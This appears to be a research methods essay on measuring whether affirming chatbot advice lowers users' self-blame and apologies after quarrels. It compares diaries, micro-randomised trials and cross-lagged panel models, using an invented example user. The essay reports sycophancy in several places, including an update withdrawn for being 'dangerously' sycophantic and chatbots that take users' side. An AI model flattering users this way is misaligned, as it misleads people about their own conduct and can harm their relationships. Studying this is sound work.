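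People's behaviour may change along with the model. After OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of conversations in which Karnam and colleagues' donors followed at least one of the chatbot's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%. Memory features may also affect the advice, since a chatbot that has stored Hanna's complaints may answer as if Paul is difficult. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that personalisation can increase sycophancy.

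Researchers should therefore record which model answered each message and whether memory was on. They could also send the same invented quarrels to the public chatbot every week. If its replies suddenly became more flattering, the researchers would know that the product had changed, but this test would miss anything the chatbot had learned about Hanna.

A sudden update could serve as a *natural experiment*, in which an outside event changes some people's exposure but not others'. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT "dangerously" sycophantic, according to a BBC headline cited by Cheng and colleagues. Suppose a panel study was already under way when such an update was released, and ChatGPT users' average self-blame then fell from 50 points to 44, while that of people who used another chatbot fell from 51 to 49. The estimated effect would be the difference between the two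 changes, a fall of 4 points.

This estimate is sound only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the update, and if the update affected blame only by making the chatbot more affirming. But updates rarely change only one thing. Anthropic notes that its model generations differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of any one change in training. Users also notice updates. ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* mentions complaints after an update altered the chatbot's "voice". Some users may switch to a competitor, which would change who is in each group. If the company reverses the update within days, few participants will have had a quarrel to discuss, and nobody will have had months of exposure.

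A lasting change in how affirming the AI's advice is would be more useful than a brief one, especially if the company introduced it for randomly chosen users first. For a few weeks or months, chance would determine whether a user received the more or less affirming version. Outside researchers would need to ask users about blame and apologies before the change, and later learn from the company who had received which version.

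## What can diary studies show?

In a diary study, people can record each quarrel within hours, giving researchers the account they need alongside the chatbot's advice. The diaries can show whether people blame themselves less, or apologise less often, after quarrels they discuss with a chatbot than after their other quarrels. This comparison alone can't show that the chatbot caused the difference, since people may take their worst quarrels to it. Researchers can address this problem by randomising what happens after each quarrel, such as whether the person consults a chatbot. They can study slower changes by repeating the diary every few months.

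### When to ask

In *experience sampling*, people answer short questionnaires during daily life. Researchers can send the questions at fixed times, as in Schumann and Ross's 12-night diary of apologies and the daily surveys in Zhao and colleagues' AI deactivation experiment. They can also send them at random times, or ask people to report whenever a certain event happens. *Methods to Assess Social Comparison Processes Within Persons in Daily Life*, a review of research on how people compare themselves with others, found that researchers most often used random signals, usually six a day for a week. They didn't always explain why they chose that number of signals or days.

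Questions sent at random times suit the study of moods, because people are always in one, but they can miss most quarrels. Suppose Hanna has four quarrels in two weeks, and her phone asks her about the past hour five times a day, between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. Even if she always answers, the questions cover at most five of those twelve hours, so they would probably catch only one or two of her quarrels. *Emotions in “the world”*, a study of anger and shame, reports this problem. When the researchers asked Americans about their emotions four times a day for a week, they found few cases of either. In Belgium they therefore used a daily diary about those two emotions, which produced 186 anger situations and 153 shame situations.

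Himmelstein, Woods and Wright (2019), in *A comparison of signal- and event-contingent ambulatory assessment of interpersonal behavior*, randomly assigned 286 people to report either when prompted at random times or after every social interaction. Over one week, the two schedules gave data of equal quality, but the people who reported after every interaction recorded more interactions.

When a report of this kind is missing, the reason is unclear. If Hanna files nothing on Tuesday, she may have had a peaceful day or been too upset to open the app. Asking every night about unreported quarrels would resolve most of these cases. *Feedback About a Person's Social Context* describes a 28-day schedule that combines the methods. Participants pressed a button after every conversation longer than five minutes, and also answered a morning questionnaire, an evening questionnaire and four prompts at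 partly random times. A diary of quarrels could leave out the random prompts, which would spare people most of the interruptions.

### One day in the diary

On a day when Hanna quarrels with Paul, her diary might look like this:

| When | Question | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|
| After the quarrel | Who was it with, and what happened? | Initials and a sentence |
| After the quarrel | How much of the blame belongs to you, the other person and circumstances? | 100 points to divide |
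| After the quarrel | How badly did each of you behave? | 0 to 10 for each person |
| 9 p.m. | Did you have a quarrel today that you haven't reported? | Yes or no |
| 9 p.m. | Whom or what did you consult about it? | Nobody, partner, friend, chatbot, other |
| 9 p.m. | What did they say? | Took my side, took the other side, saw both; text of the chat if willing |
| 9 p.m. | How would you divide the blame now? | 100 points to divide |
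| 9 p.m. | Did you apologise or try to put things right? Did the other person? | Yes or no, and how |

Hanna should record how she divides the blame before she opens the chatbot, so that researchers know her initial view. The evening questions should also cover unsettled quarrels for about a week, because she may not ring Paul until Thursday about something that happened on Sunday. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people rated after a conversation whether they would act on the advice the chatbot had given them that day. With a diary, researchers can also ask the next evening whether people followed the advice.

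The initials let researchers separate quarrels with Paul from quarrels with a colleague. In *Considering the 'with whom'* (2024), the other person's identity and role explained up to 20.5% of the variation in the quality of social interactions. If Hanna talks to the chatbot only about her quarrels with her brother Paul, researchers who ignore whom she quarrelled with could mistake the effect of that relationship for the effect of the chatbot.

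Researchers can borrow the wording of some questions from the National Study of Daily Experiences, a long-running US diary study that supplied data for *Daily exposure to stressors, daily perceived severity of stress, and mortality risk* (Glei and Weinstein, 2024). Each evening, participants answered separate questions about whether they had had an argument or disagreement and whether they had let something pass to avoid one. The question about avoided arguments would be useful because advice could change how often people quarrel. If the chatbot encouraged Hanna to confront Paul about things she used to ignore, she would report more arguments and fewer avoided ones.

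People soon learn which answers bring more questions. If reporting a quarrel adds three minutes to the evening survey, a tired participant may say there was none. In *Daily Sleep Quality and Support in Romantic Relationships*, couples answered questions about sleep and support on days without a conflict of interest. Similarly, on peaceful days, Hanna could answer a few questions about her work.

### Can people report right and wrong as they happen?

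Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014) showed in *Morality in everyday life* that moral events are common enough to sample and that people will report them. They signalled 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada by smartphone five times a day for three days. Participants said whether they had committed, experienced, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour. They described any such act in their own words and rated their happiness, sense of purpose and nine moral emotions, including guilt.

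The typical participant answered 80% of the signals. Of 13,240 reports, 28.9% described a moral or immoral event, and about half of these events concerned care or harm. People were happiest after someone had treated them well and unhappiest after someone had treated them badly. Their own good and bad deeds had a weaker link to happiness but the strongest link to their sense of purpose. Religious and nonreligious people reported committing moral and immoral acts about equally often, but religious people felt more guilt and embarrassment after immoral acts.

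These results are encouraging for a diary study of blame, because people told researchers about their own bad behaviour and how guilty they felt. But they may not have reported all of it. According to *Using Smartphones to Track Our Everyday Moral Judgments* (2014), a news report on the study, participants reported roughly three good deeds of their own for every bad one, described there as a possible sign of hypocrisy or selective awareness. People may also just behave well most of the time. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from each person's own reports alone. If people are selectively aware, an affirming chatbot could make this worse.

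Hofmann and colleagues also found that people who had done something good earlier in the day were more likely than average to do something bad later. Psychologists call this *moral licensing*, and it fits the earlier experiment in which people who had recalled helping someone then cheated more. If a chatbot's praise has the same effect, a diary could show Hanna treating Paul worse on the Monday after a flattering Sunday conversation, which a survey every three months would miss.

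### A diary of emotional support from AI

In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) used a diary to study chatbot conversations about personal problems. They recruited adults who turned to ChatGPT, Claude or similar systems for emotional support at least once a week. For two weeks, participants filled in a form soon after each conversation, recording what they had talked about, how they had felt, what had affected their trust and how satisfied they were. They could also paste in the conversation. Afterwards, the first author interviewed them for 25 to 75 minutes.

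Of the 32 people who started, 24 finished. They wrote 92 entries, just under four each, and 22 of them supplied a total of 75 transcripts. This suggests some people will share very personal conversations along with a diary, though these volunteers had said they were comfortable discussing their experiences. Half were aged 18 to 24, and the researchers excluded anyone taking mental health medication.

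Combining the sources revealed more than any one of them would have alone. Twelve participants worried about flattery or dependence, and the transcripts of six contained the kind of agreement they worried about. Seventeen described learning to shape the chatbot's replies through feedback and better prompts, and one of them said, "I have trained it to respond how I want it to respond". Researchers with only the chatbot's replies would not know how much of the affirmation users had asked for.

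One participant wrote that a method learned from the chatbot had helped in talking with a partner, and that the situation had improved. The advice may have helped to repair a conflict, but the partner might have described it differently. The form had no questions about blame, apologies or the other person's view. Participants also wrote entries only after talking to a chatbot, so Volpato and colleagues couldn't compare these entries with accounts of quarrels in which nobody used one. Their study is good evidence about how frequent users come to trust AI, but it can't show whether the conversations changed how those users judged themselves, which the researchers didn't design it to do.

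### Comparing a person's quarrels with one another

A diary that covers every quarrel allows researchers to compare those a person discussed with a chatbot with those the same person didn't. In symbols:

yᵢⱼ = aᵢ + c × xᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is the number of blame points that person i takes for quarrel j, and aᵢ is that person's usual level. xᵢⱼ is 1 if the person discussed the quarrel with a chatbot and 0 if not. The last term, eᵢⱼ, covers everything else about the quarrel. Researchers want to know c, the average difference in blame points between the quarrels a person discussed with a chatbot and the ones that same person didn't.

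Suppose Hanna gives herself 65 and 55 points for two quarrels she kept to herself, and 50 and 40 for two she discussed with the chatbot. Her averages are 60 and 45, a difference of −15. Miriam's averages are 85 and 80, a difference of −5, and the subtraction removes her higher usual level. The estimate of c is a weighted average of these differences. Stefan never consults a chatbot, so he has no difference and adds nothing to this average.

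Murphy, Janicki-Deverts and Cohen (2018), in *Receiving a hug is associated with the attenuation of negative mood*, used the same logic. They interviewed 404 adults by telephone on 14 consecutive evenings, asking about conflicts, hugs and mood. People felt worse on days with a conflict, but less so if someone had also hugged them that day. The researchers checked that this didn't simply reflect seeing more people that day, but still described the result as correlational. They had asked only whether a conflict occurred, so people may have received more hugs on days when the conflict was mild or had already ended well.

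### When people take the worst quarrels to the chatbot

People probably don't choose at random which quarrels to discuss. Suppose the chatbot has no effect on Hanna at all, and over several months she has 20 quarrels with Paul:

| Kind of quarrel | Number | Her self-blame in each | Discussed with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul behaved badly | 10 | 40 | 8 |
| Both were at fault | 10 | 60 | 2 |

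Her average self-blame is 44 points for the quarrels she discussed with the chatbot and 56 for those she didn't. The 12-point gap comes entirely from her choice of quarrels, though it looks like the effect of flattering advice. If she had instead gone to the chatbot mainly when she felt guilty, she would blame herself more in the quarrels she discussed, and this could hide a real effect of the advice.

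Researchers can reduce the error by comparing quarrels of the same kind. In the table, the gap disappears if they compare only the quarrels in which Paul behaved badly, or only those in which both were at fault. But they would have to use ratings Hanna gave before she talked to the chatbot. If she rated Paul's behaviour only at 9 p.m., the chatbot might already have convinced her that he behaved terribly. Adjusting for that rating would then remove part of the effect they want to measure.

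They could also compare her first division of the points with her second. If she goes from 60 to 50 on evenings when she uses the chatbot and stays at 60 on other evenings, the advice is a plausible cause, but not the only one. She may open the chatbot on the evenings when she can't stop thinking about a quarrel, and going over Paul's faults for three hours might lower her self-blame without any advice.

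### How many quarrels a diary collects

If people have two conflicts a week, a 14-day diary records about four per person, or about 2,000 from 500 people. Suppose each person discusses two of the four with a chatbot, and self-blame typically varies by 20 points from one conflict to the next. Researchers could then estimate the average difference in self-blame between discussed and undiscussed conflicts to within about 2 points. For Hanna alone, the margin would be about 39 points, so her drop of 15 could easily be chance. Researchers can therefore learn a good deal about chatbot users in general from a two-week diary, but almost nothing about her.

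An estimate of two conflicts a week may be too high. Participants in the hug study reported a conflict on an average of 1.93 days out of 14, or about one a week. Some reported none, and at least one reported conflicts on 12 days. The study counted several conflicts on the same day as one, so the true number may be somewhat higher.

The number of useful participants depends even more on how often people consult a chatbot, because the comparison can only use people who discussed some of their quarrels with one and not others. The table assumes 500 people who all have the same number of quarrels and the same chance of discussing each one.

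| Quarrels per person in 14 days | Share discussed with a chatbot | People with both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 438 |
| 4 | 10% | 172 |
| 2 | 50% | 250 |
| 2 | 10% | 90 |

A study of ordinary chatbot users could end up in the bottom row, with more than four-fifths of participants adding nothing to the estimate. This is another reason to recruit people who already take their conflicts to a chatbot, though this comparison only works if they don't take all of them. Researchers could also run the diary for longer. *The Role of Emotional Granularity in Critical Reflexivity* gives the usual rule of thumb that two weeks is adequate but rarer events need longer.

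### Repeating the diary to reach months

Few people would keep a nightly diary for half a year. In a *measurement burst* design, participants keep one for a week or two, stop, and start again some months later. Hanna could keep hers for two weeks in January, two in late March and two in late June. This would take 42 evenings instead of about 180 and cover about 12 quarrels, if she has two a week.

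Bursts also reveal something that a single diary can't. Suppose Hanna's average self-blame changes like this:

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Quarrels she didn't discuss | 60 | 45 |
| Quarrels she discussed | 50 | 35 |

In both months, Hanna gives herself 10 fewer points for the quarrels she discussed with the chatbot than for those she didn't. Researchers with only one of the two diaries would find this modest effect and conclude that each conversation matters a little. They would miss the 15-point fall between the diaries in her scores for quarrels she never discussed. A cumulative effect would look like this, because a general change in how she judges herself would affect all her quarrels. Comparing her quarrels within a single month cancels out such a change, along with everything else that is stable about her.

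The 15-point fall could have other causes, such as Paul behaving worse since the spring. To attribute it to the advice, researchers would need a similar group of people who had received different advice.

The National Study of Daily Experiences shows that bursts of daily surveys can be repeated over decades. It surveyed people on eight consecutive evenings in 1996–97, again in 2004–09 and again in 2017–19. Of the 2,915 people whose data Glei and Weinstein analysed, 412 completed all three rounds, but many of the others had joined only in the second or third.

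A short diary period may fall in an unusual week. *Independent trajectories of cognitive function and daily events across 9 years*, which used the same kind of eight-day diary, reports that about two-thirds of participants found the diary week as stressful as a normal one, while 16% found it more stressful and 16% less. Such differences largely cancel out across a big group, but they wouldn't if everyone kept the diary over Christmas. Staggering the start dates would prevent this.

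### Fatigue, missed entries and the effect of keeping a diary

A demanding schedule can lead people to miss many entries. In *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults*, 626 people in four European countries received more than 11 short surveys a day for nine days and answered 63% of them. They answered fewer at weekends than on weekdays, and fewer in the afternoon and evening than in the morning. Families are probably together and quarrel more at weekends and later in the day. In the hug study by Murphy and colleagues, participants had one telephone interview each evening and missed only 34 of 5,656 interviews. They also received at least $800 for taking part in the wider research, so the lighter schedule may not be the only reason they missed so few.

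Missing entries distort the results most when people skip them because of the quarrel itself. If a participant skips the diary on the nights when she feels most ashamed, her record will make her look less self-critical than she is. The next evening's survey could ask about both days, though answers about the earlier day would be less accurate.

Keeping the diary may also change people, which researchers call *reactivity*. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* distinguishes a change in what people do from a change in how they report it. Hanna might start apologising more because she knows the question is coming at nine o'clock. Or by the second week she might behave as before but stop counting anything short of shouting as a quarrel. The paper notes that some health programmes have people monitor their own exercise because monitoring can change behaviour, and that very few studies have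 examined how reactivity develops while people keep a diary.

The evidence on whether keeping a diary changes people is mixed and mostly concerns feelings. In *Does repeatedly reporting positive or negative emotions in daily life*, people's emotions did not systematically rise or fall over seven days of reporting them. But in *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment*, people became clearer about their emotions over time, however often the researchers asked. *Frequency of Intrusions and Appraisal of Related Distress After Analogue Trauma* compared people who recorded unwanted memories after each one, once a day or five times a day. The three groups did not detectably differ in how much they thought the diary had affected them. I don't find these results very reassuring, because writing down one's faults every night seems more likely to change behaviour than rating one's mood.

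Researchers can measure how much keeping a diary itself changes people's behaviour by having a random third of participants skip the first two diary bursts. If the newcomers apologise for 40% of their offences in June and the experienced diarists for 50%, the earlier diaries probably account for the difference. The diary could also weaken the effect under study, because someone who has to consider her own share of the blame every evening may be harder to flatter.

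### Letting chance decide after each quarrel

A *micro-randomised trial* randomly assigns the same person again and again, rather than once at the start of the study, as is usual. Each time Hanna reports a quarrel, the app asks her to describe either how Paul would tell the story or where the quarrel took place. It chooses between the two at random, with equal odds, and both take about the same time to answer. That evening she divides the blame between herself and Paul, and over the next few days she reports whether she apologised.

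Researchers then use the same formula as before to compare the quarrels where the app asked the perspective question with those where it didn't. Now xᵢⱼ is 1 when the app asked for Paul's side. Because the choice was random, the worst quarrels, Hanna's bad moods and the days when her husband is away will be spread about equally between the two kinds. With 2,000 quarrels, half of them with the question, researchers would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise in apologies from 50% to just over 56%.

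A laboratory experiment gives some reason to expect such a question to work. People who thought about a conflict from a third party's perspective felt less anger and distress than people who dwelt on the conflict or received no instructions. Finkel et al. based their writing exercise for married couples on this experiment. However, the participants did not have a chatbot telling them they were right. A micro-randomised trial could test whether the question still helps people who go on to consult a chatbot.

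The same method can test the advice itself. If participants used a chatbot built for the study, researchers could randomize whether it affirmed them or stayed neutral in each conversation about a new quarrel. Hanna might notice that it took her side on Sunday but not on Wednesday, and trust it less than she would trust a consistent chatbot. Researchers would also have to decide in advance which quarrels, such as those involving violence, were too serious to randomize.

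Repeated randomisation is best at detecting effects that appear soon and then fade. If the perspective question taught Hanna a habit, she would begin to consider Paul's side even when the app asked about the location. Her two kinds of quarrel would then become more alike, and the estimated effect would shrink even as the question's benefit grew. Affirming advice that slowly changed her general view of herself would cause the same problem. To detect a lasting change, a study would have to give some participants one kind of advice throughout and others a different kind.

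## What can surveys that follow the same people for months or years show?

Panel studies can show whether a rise in someone's chatbot use comes before a change in how they feel or judge themselves. At least three panel studies have followed chatbot users, for between six months and about a year. They measured loneliness and well-being, not blame, apologies or repair. Their results are mixed, partly because they depend on how researchers measure loneliness, space the surveys and analyse the answers.

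### Three panels of chatbot users

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in four Western countries four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. In each survey, people reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes, including companionship and advice on life decisions, in the past four months. Between 26% and 30% of respondents in each survey reported any such use.

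Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People whose use had increased then tended to feel more isolated in the next survey. Isolation was measured with a single question. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still turned to chatbots more, but chatbot use no longer significantly predicted a later loss of connection.

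Folk and Dunn describe the broader measure as more stable. This may explain the difference, because an effect is harder to detect in a score that changes little. The single question may also have picked up passing moods. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

The surveys also asked about major life events. People who had been through a breakup tended to feel less connected four months later, but they didn't use chatbots more, so breakups are unlikely to explain the link between chatbot use and feeling less connected. However, a list of major events would miss a month of bitter quarrels with a brother.

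In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 US users of Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how intensively people used the chatbots, whether people used them for companionship and how much people confided in them. They measured well-being as the average of six ratings, including life satisfaction, loneliness and support from others.

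People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later. Their early use did not directly predict lower well-being once the researchers had controlled for earlier well-being and later use. But people who were using the chatbots more intensively at the time of the second survey had slightly lower well-being then and spent less time with other people in person.

Zhang and colleagues interpret these results to mean that early use leads to continued use, which reduces time with other people and so lowers well-being. But they measured continued use, time with other people and final well-being in the same survey, so the order could be different. A miserable year may lead someone to see fewer people and turn to the chatbot.

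The researchers tried to address this by simulating people's use between the surveys as a mixture of their two answers. The link between use and well-being remained negative, but it weakened as they gave the first answer more weight. The simulation can't show what people actually did in the months between the surveys.

*Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) comes closest to Hanna's situation because it treats seeking advice as a separate use. It followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months. When the researchers compared people at one point in time, those who asked ChatGPT more questions or sought more advice were lonelier, and lonelier people had lower well-being. The researchers found no such link when they looked at how people changed over the six months.

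The researchers suggest that the effects may be short-lived. It is also possible that lonely people seek more advice and that the advice doesn't change how lonely they are. The researchers did link one use, programming, to falling well-being over time, but this could be a chance result because they examined at least seven uses.

We can't learn much about blame from any of this. If Hanna came to blame herself less, she could feel less lonely because the chatbot is on her side, or lonelier because Paul has stopped ringing. These panels are more useful for their methods, especially for showing how hard it is to tell cause from effect.

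### From differences between people to changes within a person

Researchers have long analysed panels with the *cross-lagged panel model*. They predict each answer from both answers in the previous survey. For self-blame and chatbot use, the equations are:

blameₜ = a + β × blameₜ₋₁ + γ × useₜ₋₁ + error

useₜ = c + δ × useₜ₋₁ + κ × blameₜ₋₁ + error

Here t is the current survey and t−1 the one before. The *cross-lagged effect* γ is the difference in later self-blame between people who blamed themselves equally in the earlier survey but used the chatbot to different extents. κ measures the opposite direction, from self-blame to later use. Both matter because Hanna may talk to the chatbot out of guilt.

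Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015) showed in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* that this model can mislead researchers when people differ in lasting ways, because adjusting for one earlier answer isn't enough to remove those differences. Researchers can then find an effect that doesn't exist, miss one that does, or get its direction wrong.

Their alternative, the *random-intercept cross-lagged panel model*, splits each answer into the average for all participants, the person's stable difference from that average, and a temporary deviation:

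useᵢₜ = average useₜ + Uᵢ + uᵢₜ

blameᵢₜ = average blameₜ + Bᵢ + bᵢₜ

Uᵢ and Bᵢ are the stable differences for person i, and uᵢₜ and bᵢₜ are the deviations. Researchers then apply the earlier equations to the deviations alone:

bᵢₜ = β × bᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + γ × uᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + error

uᵢₜ = δ × uᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + κ × bᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + error

Now γ shows whether people who use the chatbot more than *they* usually do go on to blame themselves less than *they* usually do. Suppose the averages for all participants stay the same all year, and Hanna gives these answers:

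| | January | May | September | Usual level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations about quarrels that month | 4 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Deviation in use | −1 | +3 | −2 | |
| Self-blame (out of 100) | 55 | 55 | 40 | 50 |
| Deviation in self-blame | +5 | +5 | −10 | |

Hanna used the chatbot a little less than usual in January and blamed herself a little more than usual in May. She used it much more than usual in May and blamed herself much less than usual in September. If many participants showed this pattern, γ would be negative. In practice, software estimates the stable differences between people from everyone's answers together, because an average of three answers gives only a rough estimate of one person's usual level.

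### An example in which the models disagree

Suppose that a chatbot has no effect on self-blame. Some people are quick to see faults in others, so they complain to the chatbot more and blame themselves less, and they stay like this all year. These stable differences account for half of the variation in each answer. The other half depends on what happened that month. A panel with three surveys might then produce these correlations:

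| Answers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Self-blame in January and in May | 0.50 |
| Self-blame in January and in September | 0.50 |
| Chatbot use in January and in May | 0.50 |
| Chatbot use in January and in September | 0.50 |
| Chatbot use in any survey and self-blame in any survey | −0.30 |

With the older model, the cross-lagged effect in standard deviations is:

γ = (−0.30 − 0.50 × (−0.30)) / (1 − 0.30²) = −0.16

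Self-blame would appear to fall later by 0.16 standard deviations in people who use the chatbot one standard deviation more than others. With 1,000 participants, this false effect would almost always be statistically significant. The estimate for the opposite direction would also be −0.16, so a researcher might conclude that chatbot use lowers self-blame and that low self-blame increases chatbot use.

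The false effect arises because half of Hanna's January answer about blame reflects that month's quarrels, so it is an imprecise measure of how much she usually blames herself. Her chatbot use is a further clue to her usual self-blame, so it helps predict her self-blame in May even though it hasn't changed it.

With the third survey, the newer model correctly gives a γ of zero. If September's answers depended only on May's, as in the older model, the correlation between self-blame in January and September would be about 0.27. It is still 0.50, a sign that people differ in lasting ways. Researchers can't detect this with only two surveys, so the newer model needs at least three and couldn't be used on the two Character.AI surveys.

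An effect of 0.16 would be large for this kind of research. Orth, Meier and colleagues (2022), in *Effect Size Guidelines for Cross-Lagged Effects*, collected 1,028 published effects from the older model and 302 from the newer one. They suggest treating 0.03 as small, 0.07 as medium and 0.12 as large. In the Character.AI study, the direct effect of early intensive use on later well-being was −0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.06. The result is therefore consistent with anything from a large harm to a nearly medium benefit.

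The two models also give different results on real data. Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, applied both to six surveys that asked 4,671 adolescents in Minnesota about seeing smoking in films and about their own smoking. The estimated cross-lagged effects differed between the models in size, statistical significance and even direction, and the newer model fitted the data better.

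The problem may be very common. *The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* describes a test on randomly chosen, moderately correlated pairs of variables from a large panel. The older model gave a significant "causal" effect for 98% of the pairs. Some pairs may have been cause and effect, but surely not nearly all of them.

The share of variation that is stable depends on what researchers measure. Usami reports estimates for young people in Tokyo that range from about 25% for depressive symptoms to 75% for body mass index. If nothing else changed in the invented example, the false effect would be −0.12 with a stable share of 25% and −0.14 with a stable share of 75%. So a researcher couldn't dismiss the problem just because blame varies a lot from one quarrel to the next.

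### Should researchers give up the older model?

The psychologist Richard Lucas argued in 2023 that the older model is "almost never the right choice" because it leaves out stable differences between people. *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model*, a reply to Lucas, calls blanket advice to include those differences premature. Researchers can instead measure differences such as temper or marital happiness and adjust for them. This works if they have measured everything that matters. In a study of blame, they would need to know in advance why some people confide in chatbots and others don't.

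In simulations for *A comparison of different approaches for estimating cross-lagged effects*, the older model gave biased results when something unmeasured affected both variables. Models that estimate stable differences between people, like the newer one, also gave biased results when the data didn't fit their assumptions. Nor do these models remove influences that change over time, such as a new quarrel.

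Orth, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Testing Prospective Effects in Longitudinal Research*, defend the older model for a different reason. They point out that researchers often want to know what follows from lasting differences between people, for example whether people with low self-esteem are more likely to become depressed than people with high self-esteem. The newer model removes those differences, so it can only show what happens when someone's self-esteem is lower than usual for them.

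Researchers compared seven models in ten samples of 326 to 8,259 people. The newer model fitted the data better, but the older one gave more consistent effects across samples. They recommend the older model for questions about differences between people and the newer one for questions about changes within a person.

But finding the same effect across samples is only weak evidence that it is real. If people who readily see faults in others complain to chatbots in every population sampled, the false effect of −0.16 will appear in every sample.

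The objection that the newer model discards lasting differences still matters here, because months of advice might produce such a difference. Suppose Hanna began talking to the chatbot two years before a panel started, and her self-blame fell from 60 to 45 points in the first six months and stayed there. In all three surveys, she reports four conversations a month and 45 points of self-blame. Because she never departs from her usual level, the newer model treats the whole 15-point fall as part of her character.

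With the older model, Hanna's low self-blame could contribute to an apparent effect of the chatbot, but so could the low self-blame of a woman who had given herself 45 points all her life. Researchers can't distinguish the two women with either model using only the three surveys. They would also need to know how Hanna judged herself before she began using the chatbot.

### How far apart should the surveys be?

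The interval between surveys determines which effects a panel can detect. In the earlier model of repeated advice, Hanna keeps a fixed share of any shift in her judgement each week. Without further conversations, this much would remain at the next survey:

| Share kept each week | After 1 week | After 4 weeks | After 4 months | After 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
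| 80% | 80% | 41% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 66% | 17% | 0.4% |
| 98% | 98% | 92% | 71% | 35% |

A yearly panel would miss an effect that faded within a week or even a couple of months. Singh, Verhulst and colleagues (2024) show more generally, in *Using Instrumental Variables to Measure Causation over Time in Cross-Lagged Panel Models*, that lagged effects eventually become undetectable as the interval between measurements grows.

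If Hanna kept using the chatbot, each conversation would renew the effect. She would blame herself less in every yearly survey because she had talked to it that week. Researchers would then find a link between use and self-blame within each survey, but no link between one year's use and the next year's self-blame. In the Character.AI results, lower well-being was similarly linked to current use but not directly to use a year earlier. The same pattern would appear if people turned to the chatbot because they felt bad.

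Surveys can also be too close together. Suppose that 90% of any unusually high chatbot use carries over to the next week, as does 90% of any unusually low self-blame. If one standard deviation of extra use lowers self-blame by 0.02 standard deviations a week later, the total effect of a heavy week grows at first, because the person is still using the chatbot more than usual. It reaches 0.06 standard deviations after four weeks, peaks at 0.08 after nine or ten, and falls back to 0.06 after four months and below 0.01 after a year. A panel surveyed every two or three months would have the best chance of detecting the effect.

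The best interval between surveys may also differ for blame and repair. Hanna may blame Paul more within an hour, but it could take months without apologies before he stops helping with the hospital trips.

Researchers have little guidance on how far apart to space surveys. *Is the Effect of Environmental Attitudes on Behavior Driven Solely by Unobserved Heterogeneity?* discusses this problem for surveys held a year apart. If an effect takes days or weeks, it may make more sense to examine links within the same survey than to assume a year's delay. But those links are the hardest to interpret, because they don't show which change came first.

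Better statistics can't fully solve this. In *Can Cross-Lagged Panel Modeling Be Relied on to Establish Cross-Lagged Effects?*, Muthén and Asparouhov (2024) answer no. They present six models for data from three surveys, all of which fit any such data equally well. In some of the models, the two variables affect each other within the same survey. In the usual model, each variable affects the other only by the next survey. They found that the data often give some support for the direction of an effect but reveal much less about its timing, and they suggest that researchers may need other ways of collecting data. For blame, the diaries described earlier could show the order of events within a week.

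### Friends who go over the same problem

Psychologists have studied what happens when people talk over their quarrels at length with friends. *Co-rumination* means discussing problems excessively with someone, including going over them repeatedly, speculating about them and dwelling on bad feelings. *The Mediating Role of Early Maladaptive Schemas* gives the example of friends who repeatedly discuss a girl's fight with her boyfriend and analyze it from every angle.

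In 2007, Rose, Carlson and Waller reported that this kind of confiding deepened young people's friendships but also predicted distress for some of them. *Problem Talk in Adolescence* summarises later research that found the same trade-off. Young people who co-ruminate have closer friendships, which tend to grow closer still, but they also have more symptoms of depression and anxiety, both at the time and later. *Investigating links between co-rumination and personality, social functioning, and emotional well-being* points out that most of the research concerns children and adolescents, so it may not apply fully to someone of Hanna's age.

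Researchers would have concluded that these conversations were good for people if they had measured only friendship, and bad if they had measured only distress. A panel survey on chatbot advice could mislead in the same way, because Hanna might feel better understood every month while her relationship with Paul got worse.

The topic of a conversation is also a poor guide to its effect. *Identifying Problem-Talk and Co-rumination in Adolescents’ Social Networks* distinguishes co-rumination from ordinary talk about problems, through which friends can offer validation, advice and help with coping. The two differ partly in how much people dwell on the problem. Researchers studying chatbots could count how often someone returns to the same quarrel. If they asked only how often Hanna seeks advice, she would give the same answer whether she had discussed 20 quarrels once each or one quarrel 20 times.

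The parallel has limits. A friend who listens to Hanna also confides in her, and the two grow closer. A chatbot has no quarrels of its own to share and is still available when a friend would have changed the subject, so Hanna could go over a quarrel for longer without gaining a closer friendship. The research on co-rumination also measured distress rather than blame, so it doesn't show whether friends who dissect a fight become less willing to apologise for their part in it.

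### What a panel on blame and repair would need

To catch changes like Hanna's 15-point fall, researchers would have to recruit people before they start discussing their quarrels with a chatbot. If 5% of those recruited started during the year, researchers would need 6,000 people to observe 300 who started. They could then compare how these 300 people's judgments of themselves changed with how the others' changed over the same months.

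The existing panels provide a starting point for the questions, but each would need a more specific counterpart:

| What existing panels measured | What a panel on blame and repair would measure |
|---|---|
| How often people use chatbots socially, or how intensively | How many conversations were about a conflict, with whom, and how far the replies took the user's side |
| Loneliness and well-being | How people divide the blame for recent quarrels, and how they judge similar stories about strangers |
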